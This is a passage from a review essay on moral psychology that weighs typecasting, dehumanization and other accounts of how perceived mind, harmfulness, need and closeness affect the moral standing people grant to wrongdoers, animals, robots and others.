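Typecasting and dehumanization research disagree most directly about wrongdoers. According to typecasting, doing good or evil makes a person look more like an agent. Dehumanization researchers had found that people deny criminals rationality and civility as well as warmth, and do so more when the crime is worse. Khamitov and colleagues tested which was right in six studies of U.S. adults recruited online.

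Sixty people in Study 1 read about a 23-year-old called John. In one version he spends his nights mugging people, often leaving them injured, and cheats on his girlfriend. In another he spends his nights giving people food and shelter, and in the third he works in retail. Participants rated John on the seven agency items from the 2007 survey, such as being able to make plans and work toward goals. They also answered five questions about his moral standing, including how wrong it would be to harm him and how much he deserved compassion and fairness. Both scales ran from 1 to 7.

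The volunteer scored higher on agency than the shop worker, at 5.95 against 5.06, but the mugger scored only 3.35. If good and evil deeds both cast people as agents, the mugger should have scored higher than the shop worker too. He also scored lowest on moral standing, at 4.02, compared with 5.89 for the shop worker and 6.12 for the volunteer.

People dislike muggers and may rate anyone they dislike poorly on everything. Khamitov and colleagues tested this in Study 2a, where 96 people read about a taxi driver who tortured stray cats and dogs in his basement, delivered meals to the needy or practiced the guitar. The torturer scored much lower on moral standing (3.68) than the guitarist (5.95) or the volunteer (5.88), but this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted statistically for how much participants liked the driver. After the same adjustment, the torturer still scored lower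 on agency than the other two.

The adjustment cannot establish that people withdraw protection from those they dislike and that perceived mind has little to do with it, although the result suggests this at face value. Ratings of harmfulness and likeability correlated at −0.90, so they shared about 81% of their variation, and adjusting for one also removed most of the other.

Study 2b was designed to separate the two. Its 90 participants read about a vegetarian called David. In the harmful version, David enjoys seeing meat eaters suffer and slips extra-spicy sauce into their hamburgers, but his friends find him witty. In the kind version, he volunteers at an animal shelter and annoys his friends by nagging them about their diet. In the neutral version, he sells perfume and is good company.

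This only partly worked, because participants liked the witty saboteur least of all. Of the other two Davids, they liked the perfume seller much more than the volunteer (5.32 against 3.76) but gave both practically the same moral standing. The volunteer didn't lose any protection for being annoying, so dislike alone is unlikely to explain the result for the torturer.

The 98 participants in Study 3 read about a fictional cigarette company called Initrode. Some read that its products caused much more lung cancer and heart disease than normal cigarettes, others that they caused much less, and the rest read nothing about the risk. The 84 participants in Study 4 each read that Ryan Macey had tried to hijack a bus with a knife, had stolen almost $127,000 from clients, family and friends, or taught at an elementary school.

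| Study | Target | Agency | Moral standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Volunteer | 5.95 | 6.12 |
| 1 | Shop worker | 5.06 | 5.89 |
| 1 | Mugger | 3.35 | 4.02 |
| 2b | Kind but annoying vegetarian | 5.29 | 6.06 |
| 2b | Pleasant perfume seller | 5.65 | 6.03 |
| 2b | Witty saboteur | 4.44 | 4.46 |
| 3 | Maker of less harmful cigarettes | 4.79 | 4.81 |
| 3 | Cigarette maker, risk not mentioned | 4.19 | 4.96 |
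| 3 | Maker of more harmful cigarettes | 4.03 | 4.07 |
| 4 | Teacher | 5.86 | 6.33 |
| 4 | Fraudster | 4.14 | 4.13 |
| 4 | Hijacker | 3.60 | 3.94 |

In every study, the most harmful target scored lowest on both measures. This result held for targets as different as a mugger and a company, and it is evidence against the idea that evil deeds make people look like capable agents.

But agency and standing did not always fall together. Participants saw less agency in the ordinary cigarette maker than in the maker of less harmful cigarettes, but gave it no less standing. They gave the maker of more harmful cigarettes clearly less standing than the ordinary one, though they saw about as much agency in it. They saw significantly less agency in the hijacker than in the fraudster, but did not give the hijacker significantly less standing. With roughly thirty people reading each version, the study could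 easily have missed small differences, but the company results don't fit well with the view that agency drives standing.

### How much of the lost standing runs through agency

Khamitov and colleagues do think that lower agency explains part of the loss of standing. Their evidence comes from mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. It fits two equations:

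agency = a₀ + a × harm

standing = b₀ + b × agency + c × harm

Here "harm" is 1, 2 or 3, from the least to the most harmful target. The product a × b is the indirect effect, or the change in standing that goes with the change in agency. The direct effect, c, is the rest of the change in standing. In Study 1 the indirect effect was −0.48 and the direct effect −0.63. Each step up in harm therefore lowered John's standing by about 1.11 points, and the indirect effect made up 43% of that drop.

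In the first five studies, the 95% confidence interval for the indirect effect excluded zero, though only barely in Study 1. The share of the effect mediated by agency ranged from about a fifth for the cigarette company, and a little more for the vegetarian, to about four-fifths for the taxi driver.

The weakest evidence is for b, the link between perceived agency and moral standing. The researchers randomly assigned people to read about a harmful or a harmless man, so they can conclude that harm lowered both ratings. But they didn't manipulate how much agency people saw in him. Participants who credited John with more agency also gave him more standing, but they may have done both because they took a kinder view of him. People could also first decide that a man deserves no protection and then describe him as mindless.

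The agency scale adds to the difficulty because three of its seven items concern whether the person can tell right from wrong and try to do the right thing, understand how others feel, and restrain himself. People have some reason to rate a man who tortures cats lower on all three, however clever he is. In Khamitov and colleagues' factor analysis of the Study 4 ratings, these three items grouped with qualities such as warmth, while planning, thought and memory formed a separate group. Weisman and colleagues had found a similar division in their work on 40 capacities. *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents* does not give separate averages for the two groups, so much of the reduction in perceived agency may reflect a judgment that harmful agents lack decency.

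Study 5 comes closest to varying agency directly. It tested two explanations for why people deny agency to wrongdoers. People might infer from senseless cruelty that the wrongdoer lacks reason and self-control, or they might want to punish him and play down his mind to feel less guilty about it. The 114 participants read that John mugs people either for fun or because he needs money for food, and imagined that his victim was either a gang member or their own mother.

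The results favored inference. Participants saw more agency in the hungry mugger (3.79) than in the one who did it for fun (3.26). The choice of victim had no detectable effect on perceived agency, although people wanted revenge far more when John had mugged their mother. The choice of victim did affect a broader measure of humanness, which asked whether John seemed warm, cultured, robotic or unrestrained like an animal. Khamitov and colleagues suggest that people who want to punish someone may wish to see him as less than human, but also need to see him as having enough of a mind to be held responsible.

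Participants gave the hungry mugger more moral standing than the other mugger (4.63 against 3.80), as the mental-status view predicts. But hunger also makes a thief easier to pity, and participants rated him as slightly less harmful. The victim's identity had a larger effect. John's standing fell from 4.79 when he mugged a gang member to 3.57 when he mugged the participant's mother. His perceived agency hardly changed, so people can evidently withdraw protection from someone without first deciding that he has less of a mind.

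It is also unclear whether agency has an independent effect. When the researchers entered agency and humanness together into the mediation analysis in Study 4, only agency mediated the effect. In the supplementary analysis of Study 5, which also included experience, only humanness did, and the indirect effect through agency was 0.02. Agency and the denial of humanness were so strongly correlated in Study 4 (−0.83) that small chance differences in the sample could determine which variable appeared to be the mediator.

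Study 5 poses another problem for typecasting. The mugger who seemed less of an agent also scored lower on experience (4.81 against 5.23), but he should have seemed more able to feel if agency and experience trade off.

### Robots that attack

Swiderska and Küster (2020), in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, asked whether people deny mind to harmful machines in the same way. Some theories of how people humanize objects predict that people would instead attribute more mind to them, because a robot that attacks its owner acts in an unexpectedly human way.

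In the first experiment, 125 people read about a caregiver robot and an elderly man who trips. In one version the robot attacks him, and in the other it fails to support him. Participants saw less agency and less consciousness in the robot that attacked than in the one that failed to support him, but about the same capacity to feel. The effect on agency was modest, accounting for about 5% of the relevant variation.

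The second experiment used pictures, and its results were less clear. The 112 participants saw a robot attack the man with a club, reach out to help him or do nothing. Ratings of agency did not differ significantly between the three. The helpful robot seemed more able to feel than the attacker (3.39 against 2.67), but the robot that did nothing scored lowest, at 2.42. Swiderska and Küster note that people may have read the helpful robot's facial expression as fear. So the experiment shows, if anything, that helping raised a robot's perceived mind, and it gives little reason to think that attacking lowered it.

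In the third experiment, 129 people watched short animations in which either a robot or a human kicked a man in the back or ran to help him as he fell. This time the attacker scored lower than the helper on agency, experience and consciousness, and this was much the same for the robot and the human. Overall, participants saw about as much agency in the robot as in the human, but far less experience.

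Swiderska and Küster conclude that their results consistently favor dehumanization over typecasting. That is a fair reading of the first and third experiments but overstates the support from the second. They also asked how wrong the robots' actions were and, in the third experiment, how much the man suffered, but they did not ask whether the robots deserved less protection.

### Two meanings of agency

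The two theories conflict less than Khamitov and colleagues' results suggest, because "agency" means something different in each. Gray and Wegner measured blame, praise and intention, while Khamitov and colleagues measured the capacity to think, plan, remember and control oneself. So a man who kicks a pensioner on purpose can deserve all the blame and still seem stupid and out of control.

Participants in the animated attack experiment rated the kick as much more intentional than the rescue (6.30 against 4.52 on a seven-point scale), as typecasting predicts, but also rated the attacker lower on mental capacity, as dehumanization research predicts. Similarly, participants in the picture experiment thought the robot with the club was more active and acted more intentionally than the other two, but did not credit it with more agency in the cognitive sense.

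Khamitov and colleagues anticipate this response and argue that intention is a poor basis for a theory of moral agents, because people readily see intention in anyone's actions, whether good, bad or neutral. They treat blame as a possible result of seeing agency, not as agency itself. People can blame someone who acted on impulse or without a good reason, though they may blame a person less because he is mentally impaired.

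They have a point, because Gray and Wegner linked moral agency to the agency dimension of the 2007 survey, which includes planning and self-control. That link does not hold for wrongdoers. Khamitov and colleagues suggest that typecasting may still hold for people who do good, or may apply only to how much wrongdoers seem to feel. Even then, as Arico also argued, people may think a cruel man feels little because he seems callous, without casting him in any role.

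The theories also deal with different kinds of concern. Typecasting studies mostly measure how much people think something would hurt a person, while Khamitov and colleagues measured how much protection people think a person deserves. The volunteer in Study 1 had as much standing as the shop worker, whereas Gray and Wegner's participants gave more of the pain-causing tablets to Mother Teresa than to a technician. These results are consistent if people think that a good person deserves as much protection as anyone else but needs less of it.

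The choice of targets matters more than any of this for the question of weaker minds. Every low-agency person in these six studies is a wrongdoer, and people apparently judged his mind to be weak because of what he had done. An infant's mind is weak for other reasons, and it has harmed nobody. To support the mental-status view, a study would have to show that people give less protection to an innocent being because they see less agency in it. Piazza and two colleagues had earlier found, using a narrower definition of agency, that animals' moral standing depended on their harmfulness and not on their agency.

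In *Blaming, praising, and protecting our humanity*, Bastian, Laham and colleagues (2011) suggest another reason not to treat mind as a single quantity. They examined in two studies how small differences in perceived humanness affect whether people blame someone, praise them, or think them worthy of moral concern and rehabilitation. Different human qualities went with different judgments. Blame depended more on the qualities that separate humans from animals, such as rationality, than on emotional warmth. This agrees with the typecasting finding that people blame a less capable person less. If protection depends on other qualities, as the general result suggests, someone who seems less rational could be blamed less without losing any protection.

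More recent work casts doubt on whether dehumanization is the right name for what happens to criminals. In *The roles of dehumanization and moral outrage in retributive justice* (2013), Bastian and two colleagues reported that the more people dehumanized offenders, the harsher the punishments they favored. Brennan, Enock and Over (2024) revisited this kind of finding in six preregistered studies, reported in *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions*. They first reproduced the effect with their own materials, but then found that the number of undesirable traits people saw in the criminal, rather than dehumanization, predicted punishment.

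The objection applies to Khamitov and colleagues' humanness scale too. Most of the human qualities on it are pleasant ones, such as being warm, open-minded and cultured. A participant who rates a hijacker low on all of them may still think he is fully human, but bad. If so, the mental-status view loses some of its best evidence about people, because offenders would be losing protection for being bad rather than for having less of a mind.

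### Scales and thresholds of moral status

A philosopher can still hold that a greater mind deserves more, whatever ordinary people do. Sebo (2022) observes in *Moral Circle Explosion* that opinion on which minds count at all has shifted from Kant's emphasis on reason toward Bentham's emphasis on feeling. Sytsma and Machery suggest that the long-running division between these two camps reflects the two cues ordinary people use. But people can agree that a mouse has some moral standing and still disagree about whether it has as much as a person.

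On a scale account, moral status keeps rising with mental capacity. This view is appealing because it explains why a human should come before a dog, and a dog before a mouse, without simply favoring one's own species. But the scale doesn't stop at the ordinary adult, so a brilliant woman would have a higher moral status than her less gifted brother. And a being as far above humans in mental capacity as humans are above dogs could use the same reasoning to put its own interests first.

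The usual reply is that moral status has a threshold. Jeff McMahan and Allen Buchanan both discussed this idea in 2009, in work on whether people with enhanced minds would outrank everyone else. In symbols, with C for mental capacity and T for the threshold:

scale: status rises whenever C rises

threshold: status is full whenever C is at least T

The right to vote depends on reaching a threshold. Citizens get one vote at 18 and don't get more as they grow older. If moral status likewise depends on being a person who can understand reasons and answer for their actions, ordinary adults would already have it in full, and a mind that reasons better could not have more.

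This reply works best for ordinary adults. Infants and some people with severe cognitive disabilities may fall below a threshold based on reasoning, so defenders of the reply must explain separately what these people are owed. A lower threshold, such as the ability to feel pain, would include them but would also give full status to mice.

Anyone who thinks that persons have a different moral status from dogs already accepts that a large enough difference in mind can matter morally. A much greater mind might claim that some ability humans lack marks a second threshold above them. Defenders of a single threshold have to explain why no ability beyond reasoning and being held accountable could matter in the same way. It isn't enough to say that no human can think of such an ability, since a dog couldn't have thought of accountability either.

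Of the nine men in the table above, the five with agency scores over 5 had moral standing between 5.89 and 6.33, and among them more agency made little difference. The other four, the mugger, the saboteur, the fraudster and the hijacker, had agency scores below 4.5 and standing between 3.94 and 4.46. Khamitov and colleagues' participants may have used an agency threshold, but they may just as well have separated the innocent from the guilty. An innocent man with an agency score of 3.5 would help to distinguish these explanations, but none of the six studies included one.

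## The conditional view: feeling, harmlessness, need and closeness decide

People see little agency in infants and in muggers, but they protect infants far more readily. Both can feel pain, but an infant has harmed nobody, can't look after himself and usually has a family who love him. A mugger is dangerous and seems able to fend for himself, and most people want him kept away from them. The conditional view is one possible explanation. It holds that differences like these decide who gets protection, and that low agency only seems to matter because it so often comes with harmlessness, need and closeness.

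The evidence for this view comes from researchers who were mostly trying to answer other questions. A simple equation shows how it differs from its two rivals:

standing = a + f × feeling − h × harmfulness + n × need + c × closeness + g × agency

Here a is a constant, and each other letter is how much moral standing changes when its feature rises by one point and the other features stay the same. The value of g is zero on the conditional view and positive on the mental-status view.

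The typecasting view is harder to place, because on that view agency could affect standing by way of perceived feeling. If perceived feeling changes by k points when agency rises by one point, the total effect of agency on standing is:

g + f × k

Typecasting requires k to be negative. A study that adjusts for perceived feeling measures only g, so a result of zero would count against the mental-status view but not against typecasting.

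### Feeling and intelligence

Sytsma and Machery tested whether feeling and intelligence each give a being moral standing. In their experiments, which Theriault and Young (2014) describe in *Taking an "Intentional Stance" on Moral Psychology*, participants judged whether it was acceptable for humans to perform lethal experiments on various beings. Sytsma and Machery defined agency as higher intelligence, including language, creativity and a sophisticated culture.

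In the first experiment, participants' answers about monkeys depended on the monkeys' capacity to feel and not on their agency, as the 2007 mind survey would suggest. In the second, about a newly discovered race of aliens, participants objected more to experiments on aliens with agency, and the aliens' capacity to feel made no difference. In the third, about a single alien, agency mattered again, and feeling also had a small effect.

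The alien results are a problem for the conditional view, because they suggest that g is above zero. Part of the effect may come from a wish to save a civilization, since someone can object to killing aliens who have music and poetry without thinking that each alien counts for more. But this can't be the whole explanation, because agency still mattered when there was only one alien. Theriault and Young suggest that feeling may count for more when people judge individuals than when they judge groups.

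Sytsma and Machery also point to a debate at Valladolid in 1550 and 1551 about whether the Spanish could rightfully enslave the indigenous people of the Americas. Sepúlveda argued that they could, because these people were uncivilized. Las Casas replied that they had sophisticated societies and languages and lived under their own laws. The argument was not about whether they could suffer. Theriault and Young also quote a papal decree that calls the indigenous people "truly men", able to understand the Catholic faith. They attribute it to Las Casas's success, though Pope Paul III issued it in 1537, before the debate. People on both sides treated rationality as a protection against slavery. Some of the Spanish may have doubted their victims' rationality because they profited from forced labor.

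Theriault and Young suggest that intelligence earns protection because people feel obliged to take a rational being's goals seriously. When a rational adult complains of mistreatment, others must either address the complaint or justify ignoring it, but a parent can comfortably overrule a child who says that being made to eat broccoli is mistreatment.

Outside these experiments, feeling usually matters more. Jaeger and Bosten (2026), in *The Relation Between Attributions of Mental Capacities and Moral Standing*, surveyed 1,255 people in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines, because most earlier evidence came from Western participants. In all six countries, a being's moral standing was most strongly related to its perceived capacity for pleasure and pain, though agency may still matter.

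*Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* (Myers, Preston and Sanborn, 2025) estimates g more directly. In its third study, 163 British students read that two criminals had each captured a victim. Some read that the criminals would kill their victims painlessly, and others that they would torture them and let them go. For every pair of seven possible victims, the students said which criminal they would stop, which act was worse, which criminal was more evil and which deserved more punishment. They also rated each victim's agency and experience from 1 to 5. In the last two columns below, a positive number means that students tended to favor that victim over the others.

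| Victim | Agency | Experience | Concern about torture | Concern about killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.89 | 4.92 | +0.67 | +0.85 |
| Orangutan | 4.21 | 4.30 | +0.44 | +0.53 |
| Dog | 3.65 | 4.08 | +0.35 | +0.51 |
| Octopus | 3.11 | 2.85 | −0.13 | −0.21 |
| Cow | 2.80 | 3.17 | −0.07 | −0.22 |
| Ant | 2.66 | 2.19 | −1.01 | −1.01 |
| Pigeon | 2.45 | 2.58 | −0.59 | −0.50 |

Agency and experience are strongly correlated here (0.82), but two pairs of animals help separate them. Students thought the ant was slightly better at thinking than the pigeon but less able to feel, and they showed much less concern for the ant. They rated the octopus above the cow on agency and below it on experience, and cared about the two roughly equally.

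Myers and colleagues estimated both effects statistically. Each extra point of experience went with 0.46 more concern, and each extra point of agency went with 0.01 less, which is indistinguishable from zero. So g was about zero in this study, as the conditional view predicts. The correlation of 0.82 also fits poorly with typecasting, because students thought that animals with less agency generally felt less, which suggests that k is positive. However, the study compared species, and Gray and Wegner were mainly concerned with differences between people.

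Agency did matter in Myers and colleagues' second study, which asked a different question. In it, 161 students said whether torture or killing would be worse for each of 22 victims, half of them human. Students leaned toward calling killing worse when they saw more agency in a victim, and toward calling torture worse when they saw more experience. They judged torture clearly worse for a baby, a child and a person with a severe mental disability, much as they did for animals. They didn't clearly judge either one worse for a doctor or a chief executive.

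So low agency may affect which harms people most want to prevent, even if it doesn't affect how much they care overall. Or people might see less wrong in killing a person who can't plan for the future. The students compared the two harms on a single scale, so the study can't distinguish these explanations. Myers and colleagues think it more likely that people vividly imagine a baby's pain. Their third study separated torture from killing, but the only human in it was "a person", so it can't show which explanation is right for people with low agency.

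Other research on animals suggests that intelligence earns some moral standing apart from feeling. *Animal Images Database*, which presents a set of photographs for use in research, reviews earlier work showing that people tend to think more intelligent animals also feel more, but that thinking and feeling each increased moral consideration when researchers varied them separately. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* likewise cites evidence that people tend to rank beings that fall short of personhood by their cognitive ability.

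These experiments and Sytsma and Machery's test cause better than Myers and colleagues' correlations do, because the researchers varied how intelligent the being was. The strict version of the conditional view, in which low agency does not reduce a being's moral standing, is therefore probably wrong. A weaker version, in which intelligence adds a little standing and feeling adds more, could still be right.

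### Dangerous animals lose standing

Harmlessness is easy to overlook because the usual examples of weak minds, such as infants and puppies, are also harmless. Piazza, Landy and Goodwin (2014), in *Cruel nature*, argued that earlier research had concentrated on feeling and intelligence and neglected disposition, meaning whether a being tends to be harmful or benevolent. They expected disposition to matter at least as much as the other two, and tested this in four studies of how people judge animals.

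People gave harmful animals less moral standing than neutral or benevolent ones, and differences in perceived feeling or intelligence did not account for the gap. This means h is above zero in the previous equation. Unlike the loss in typecasting, this loss does not require a change in perceived feeling. People may think a vicious animal feels as much pain as any other but care less about its pain.

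Piazza and colleagues also separated an animal's harmful disposition from its harmful agency. In these studies, they defined agency narrowly as the capacity to act effectively and achieve one's goals. Disposition accounted for most of the effect on moral standing. For example, an elephant can easily kill a person but has a reputation for gentleness, while a small snake may seem malicious but have little ability to do harm. If disposition matters more, the snake loses more standing than the elephant.

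The loss came mainly from concern for human welfare, so people seem to withdraw protection from an animal because it threatens them or others like them. On the typecasting view, a being that can't do wrong should look like a patient, and hardly anyone thinks a shark can do wrong. If people nevertheless give sharks little protection, low moral agency isn't enough to secure protection. Gray and Wegner could reply that people do blame sharks a little, or that people see sharks as patients it would be unwise to protect.

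The findings may not apply fully to people, since human wrongdoers seemed to lose standing partly because they were seen as having less agency. In *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents*, Khamitov and colleagues suggest that people expect more agency from humans than from animals, so they notice a lack of it more easily in humans. The two sets of results are compatible if an animal's cunning has little effect on its standing, while a person's apparent lack of reason has somewhat more.

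### The need for care

People may respond differently to a badly hurt adult and a badly hurt child, even though both need help equally. The psychologist Daniel Batson and three colleagues tested this in 2005. Batson (2009) describes the study in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*. Women at the University of Kansas read a trial article for a newspaper feature about volunteering, in which a student helped Kayla through rehabilitation exercises for a severely broken leg. The versions differed only in who Kayla was, which was either a 20-year-old student, a three-year-old child, a five-year-old dog or a four-month-old puppy.

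The women then rated how much empathic concern they felt, which Batson defines as emotion felt for someone in need, such as sympathy, compassion or tenderness. On a scale from 1 to 7, the averages were 4.25 for the student, 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy. The women felt significantly less concern for the student than for each of the others, even though they rated her as the most similar to themselves.

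Batson thinks empathic concern grew out of parental care, which in humans is flexible enough to extend to strangers and even to pets. He concludes that concern for strangers doesn't come from seeing oneself in them. If he is right, we would expect people to feel more for a stranger who resembles their offspring than for one who resembles themselves.

Low agency could explain most of these results equally well, since the student is the only one of the four with an adult human mind. But the dog scored 0.38 points higher than the puppy, which neither explanation predicts, because a puppy is more infantile than a grown dog and presumably no better at planning. The difference is small enough that it may be due to chance. Batson treats the dog as offspring-like because it is a pet, but if a five-year-old dog counts as offspring-like, it is hard to name a sympathetic creature that doesn't.

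The experiment may also have changed how much help Kayla seemed to need. In Batson's account, people feel empathic concern only if they perceive another's need and value the other's welfare. A three-year-old with a broken leg may seem needier than a student with the same injury, because she won't understand why the exercises have to hurt. Empathic concern also differs from moral standing, since a woman can feel sorrier for an injured dog than for an injured student and still rescue the student first from a burning building.

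In *A Theory of Vulnerability-Based Morality* (2014), the psychologist Anton Dijker likewise traces moral concern to a parental care response and argues that perceived vulnerability triggers that response. This is close to the typecasting view, which also connects protection with seeing someone as vulnerable, but the two differ on what makes a being look vulnerable.

A moral dyad starts with an act that one party does to another, so people find the patient partly by looking for the agent. Parental care can start with just a vulnerable being, without an agent. Adults reach out to a toddler at the top of a staircase, although nobody has wronged him and he may be enjoying himself. The being doesn't have to feel anything at that moment either, as Batson notes with the example of an unconscious accident victim. A care response also doesn't require the trade-off in typecasting between responsibility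 and vulnerability. For example, a surgeon who has saved many lives is still vulnerable when she is pinned under a car.

The two mechanisms also make different predictions about weak beings that don't look like infants. Suppose a large, bearded man has lost much of his memory and ability to plan after a brain injury, but is otherwise healthy, calm and safe at home. On the typecasting view, people who know about the injury should hold him less responsible for what he does and see him as easier to hurt. Batson's explanation gives little reason to expect this, because the man doesn't resemble a child. On Dijker's theory, people's feelings depend on the situation, so they may feel little for him while he sits in his kitchen but a great deal if he wanders into traffic.

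Batson and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish between these predictions, because its low-agency characters were a small child and two pets. Adding an injured lizard would have helped. If people protect beings because their minds are weak, they should feel for the lizard too, but if they respond to likeness to offspring, they should feel much less for it.

### Allies, rivals and outsiders

The primatologist Frans de Waal, who commented on Batson's essay, liked the parental explanation but thought that empathy also depends on identification. He compared identification to a portal that is always open to family, ajar to more distant people and firmly shut to some others. His evidence included a finding that mice became more sensitive to pain after seeing another mouse in pain, but only if the two knew each other. Batson replied that people can care about someone without first projecting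 themselves into that person's situation.

Research by Waytz and Young suggests that closeness also affects what kind of mind people see. In *Morality for Us versus Them*, they define close others as people who are similar to us, belong to our groups and are likeable, or whom we would like to be close to. They propose that people attend more to the feelings of close others and more to the plans and intentions of distant ones. If so, people should see close others as moral patients and distant others as moral agents.

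In one set of studies, Americans wrote a short essay about either how to predict what a foreign country would do or how to form an alliance with it. Those who wrote about prediction then gave relatively more attention to the country's capacity to plan and intend than to its capacity to feel. In one of the studies, they also held the country more responsible. Those who wrote about an alliance gave the country somewhat more moral rights, although that difference was only marginally significant.

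The two cases involved the same country and differed only in the participants' goal. This raises a possible problem for every study that uses perceived agency to predict moral standing. People may see a lot of agency in a rival because they need to anticipate him, and care less about him because he is a rival. Perceived agency would then correlate with lower concern without causing it.

Waytz and Young found something similar in real conflicts. Israelis said that Israelis who supported the bombing of Gaza did so out of love for their own people, while Palestinians attributed Israeli aggression to hatred. Palestinians attributed their own side's violence to love of their group. American Democrats and Republicans also saw their own side as motivated by love and the other side by hatred. The stronger this bias, the less willing people were to negotiate or vote for a compromise.

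In another study that Waytz and Young discuss, Americans listened to soldiers describe atrocities they had committed and their reasons for them. Participants remembered fewer of the atrocities and more of the justifications when the soldiers seemed to be American than when they seemed to be Afghan. Waytz and Young interpret this to mean that participants saw their own side's soldiers as patients who had been forced to act. They concede that favoritism toward one's own side would also explain the result, and that the idea that people see those close to them as patients and distant people as agents needs more targeted tests.

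If the idea is right, outsiders can lose protection in two ways. People may see an enemy as calculating and hostile, with too much agency to be a victim, or see a despised group as irrational and animal-like, with too little agency to deserve respect. Typecasting explains only the enemy's loss of protection, and the mental-status view explains only the despised group's. The conditional view can explain both, because neither group is close and both may seem threatening.

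### What the four features don't explain

Gray and Wegner's study of pain-causing tablets is a good test of the conditional view because the possible recipients differed on several of these features. Harmfulness explains why participants gave the serial killer the most pain, and need explains why they spared the orphan and the rape victim. Waytz and Young note that participants treated the saintly figures better than the killer, and suggest that people see more patiency in those they would like to be close to.

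But participants also gave the saintly figures more pain and less pleasure than the teacher and the technician. Mother Teresa is at least as harmless as a radiology technician and presumably better liked, so if harmlessness and closeness decided, participants should have treated her better than the technician. A defender of the conditional view could say that she seems to need less because she is strong enough to cope. But if "need" includes how well someone can bear pain, the conditional view relies on typecasting's explanation.

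The pain ratings raise the same difficulty. Participants thought spilled coffee would hurt a man less if he had led a walkout over green policies. Nothing in the story made him more dangerous, more distant or less in need of care than his colleague. The conditional view holds that perceived feeling affects protection, but it doesn't explain why people see more feeling in one man than in another. Typecasting offers an explanation, though the man's toughness is a plausible alternative.

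So both views can be partly right. Typecasting is mainly a claim about k, the effect of agency on perceived feeling, while the conditional view is about how much weight people give to feeling and the other features. They conflict over whether a being gains any protection when its agency is low for reasons unrelated to morality.

The conditional view is also too flexible until researchers measure how much each of its four features counts. A wolf cub with a broken leg, for example, feels pain and needs care, but it will grow into a dangerous animal and belongs to nobody. Without those weights, the view can't predict whether people would save the cub, and it could explain either answer afterwards. A stricter test would estimate the weights from how people treat one set of beings, then use them to predict how people treat another.

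The most direct test would describe two beings who match on all four features and differ only in how well they plan and remember. This is difficult because, for example, anyone who reads that a man can't plan his day or remember where he lives will also conclude that he needs help.

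## Does low ability, without any moral role, make someone look vulnerable?

When two colleagues travel together, one often makes all the arrangements and the other goes along. If people think a fall would hurt the follower more, then weakness alone can make a person look like a patient, and typecasting would apply to any being with a weaker mind. Gray and Wegner took this possibility seriously because it would mean the effect has nothing to do with morality.

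Studies 4a and 4b were meant to rule out the possibility that low ability alone makes someone look vulnerable. They compared moral agency with general agency, meaning power, determination and influence in matters that aren't moral. If they succeeded, their results count against the typecasting view of weaker minds, because a mind can be weak without having any moral role.

### Dodging a bill and booking a flight

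In Study 4a, 103 people read a story about two men, Jeffrey and Michael. In about half of the cases, Jeffrey got Michael to join him in leaving a restaurant without paying, and in the rest, he got Michael to join him in booking a particular set of flights for a business trip. Participants rated which man had acted more intentionally. They also read that each man tripped and scraped his hands on the sidewalk, and rated which of them felt more pain. On the seven-point scale, ratings above 4 meant Jeffrey and those below 4 meant Michael.

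| What Jeffrey led | Who acted more intentionally? | Who felt more pain? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a restaurant without paying | 5.51 | 3.47 |
| Booking flights | 5.30 | 4.09 |

Participants thought Jeffrey had acted more intentionally in both versions, to about the same degree. But they thought the fall hurt him less only if he had led the way out of the restaurant. The difference between 3.47 and 4.09 is statistically significant but modest, at a little under half a standard deviation.

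The typecasting view of weaker minds requires that low influence alone make someone look vulnerable, so both pain ratings should be below 4. The conditional view predicts no difference for the flights, because choosing flights doesn't make Jeffrey more dangerous or Michael needier. On the mental-status view, Jeffrey might seem to have slightly more mind and therefore to feel slightly more pain. The rating of 4.09 is in that direction, but it doesn't differ significantly from 4.

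A null result from about fifty people is weak evidence that there is no effect. The 95% confidence interval around 4.09 runs from about 3.7 to 4.5, so the follower could still seem more sensitive by about as much as the man with the planted cocaine did in Study 5. The story also does little to make Michael look weak, since he may let his colleague choose the flights just because he doesn't care about them.

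Even if the result is right, low ability could still matter indirectly. The previous section used k for the change in perceived feeling when agency rises by one point. It can be split into two parts:

k = e + m × t

Under moral typecasting, the more moral agency people attribute to a being, the less feeling they see in it. Study 4a suggests that ability has almost no direct effect on perceived feeling. A less able being should then seem more sensitive only if people also see it as less of a moral agent, and so hold it less responsible for what it does.

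Low ability alone could plausibly make a toddler look vulnerable, or Matthew, whose intellectual disability led people to hold him less responsible. This is much less plausible for a bookkeeper who is slower than her colleagues. Hardly anyone would blame her less for stealing from the till, so typecasting gives no reason to expect people to see her as easier to hurt. The inference from "less capable" to "patient" works only for beings too incapable to be held fully responsible for their actions, and most differences in ability between adults are much smaller than that.

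### The chief executive and the psychopath

In Study 4b, Gray and Wegner gave Michael more general agency and Jeffrey more moral agency. Michael was the chief executive of a large software company who had worked his way up from the mail room. Jeffrey worked in a nursing home but was secretly a psychopath who enjoyed hurting people, and especially animals. Thirty people compared the two men's qualities. Another 35 read that both men were out walking one night while an evil murderer was on the loose, and guessed which was more likely to be the victim.

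On the same seven-point scale, participants saw Michael as more powerful (1.77), determined (1.70), dominant (2.60) and daring (3.23), and Jeffrey as more capable of evil (5.33). They also saw Michael as the likelier victim (2.77). If power keeps people from looking like victims, participants should have picked Jeffrey, the nursing-home worker. Gray and Wegner argue that they picked Michael because he has less moral agency.

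A simpler explanation is that a psychopath seems dangerous to attack, because he likes hurting people and would presumably fight back. A murderer might also prefer a rich victim to a poor one. In both cases, participants were predicting whom a murderer would choose or manage to kill, which they could do without judging which man was more sensitive or more deserving of protection.

The study also didn't compare the same chief executive with a harmless nursing-home worker, which is the comparison that matters most for weaker minds. If people picked the worker as the likely murder victim, it would mean that lower power does make someone look more like a victim, and that Jeffrey's psychopathy had hidden the effect. Study 4b suggests that a capacity for evil outweighs a lack of power when people guess who will be murdered, but it doesn't show that a lack of power has no effect.

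Gray and Wegner write that typecasting "may be restricted to the moral domain". Study 4a gives that claim some support, and Study 4b adds little further support.

### Attention to the body

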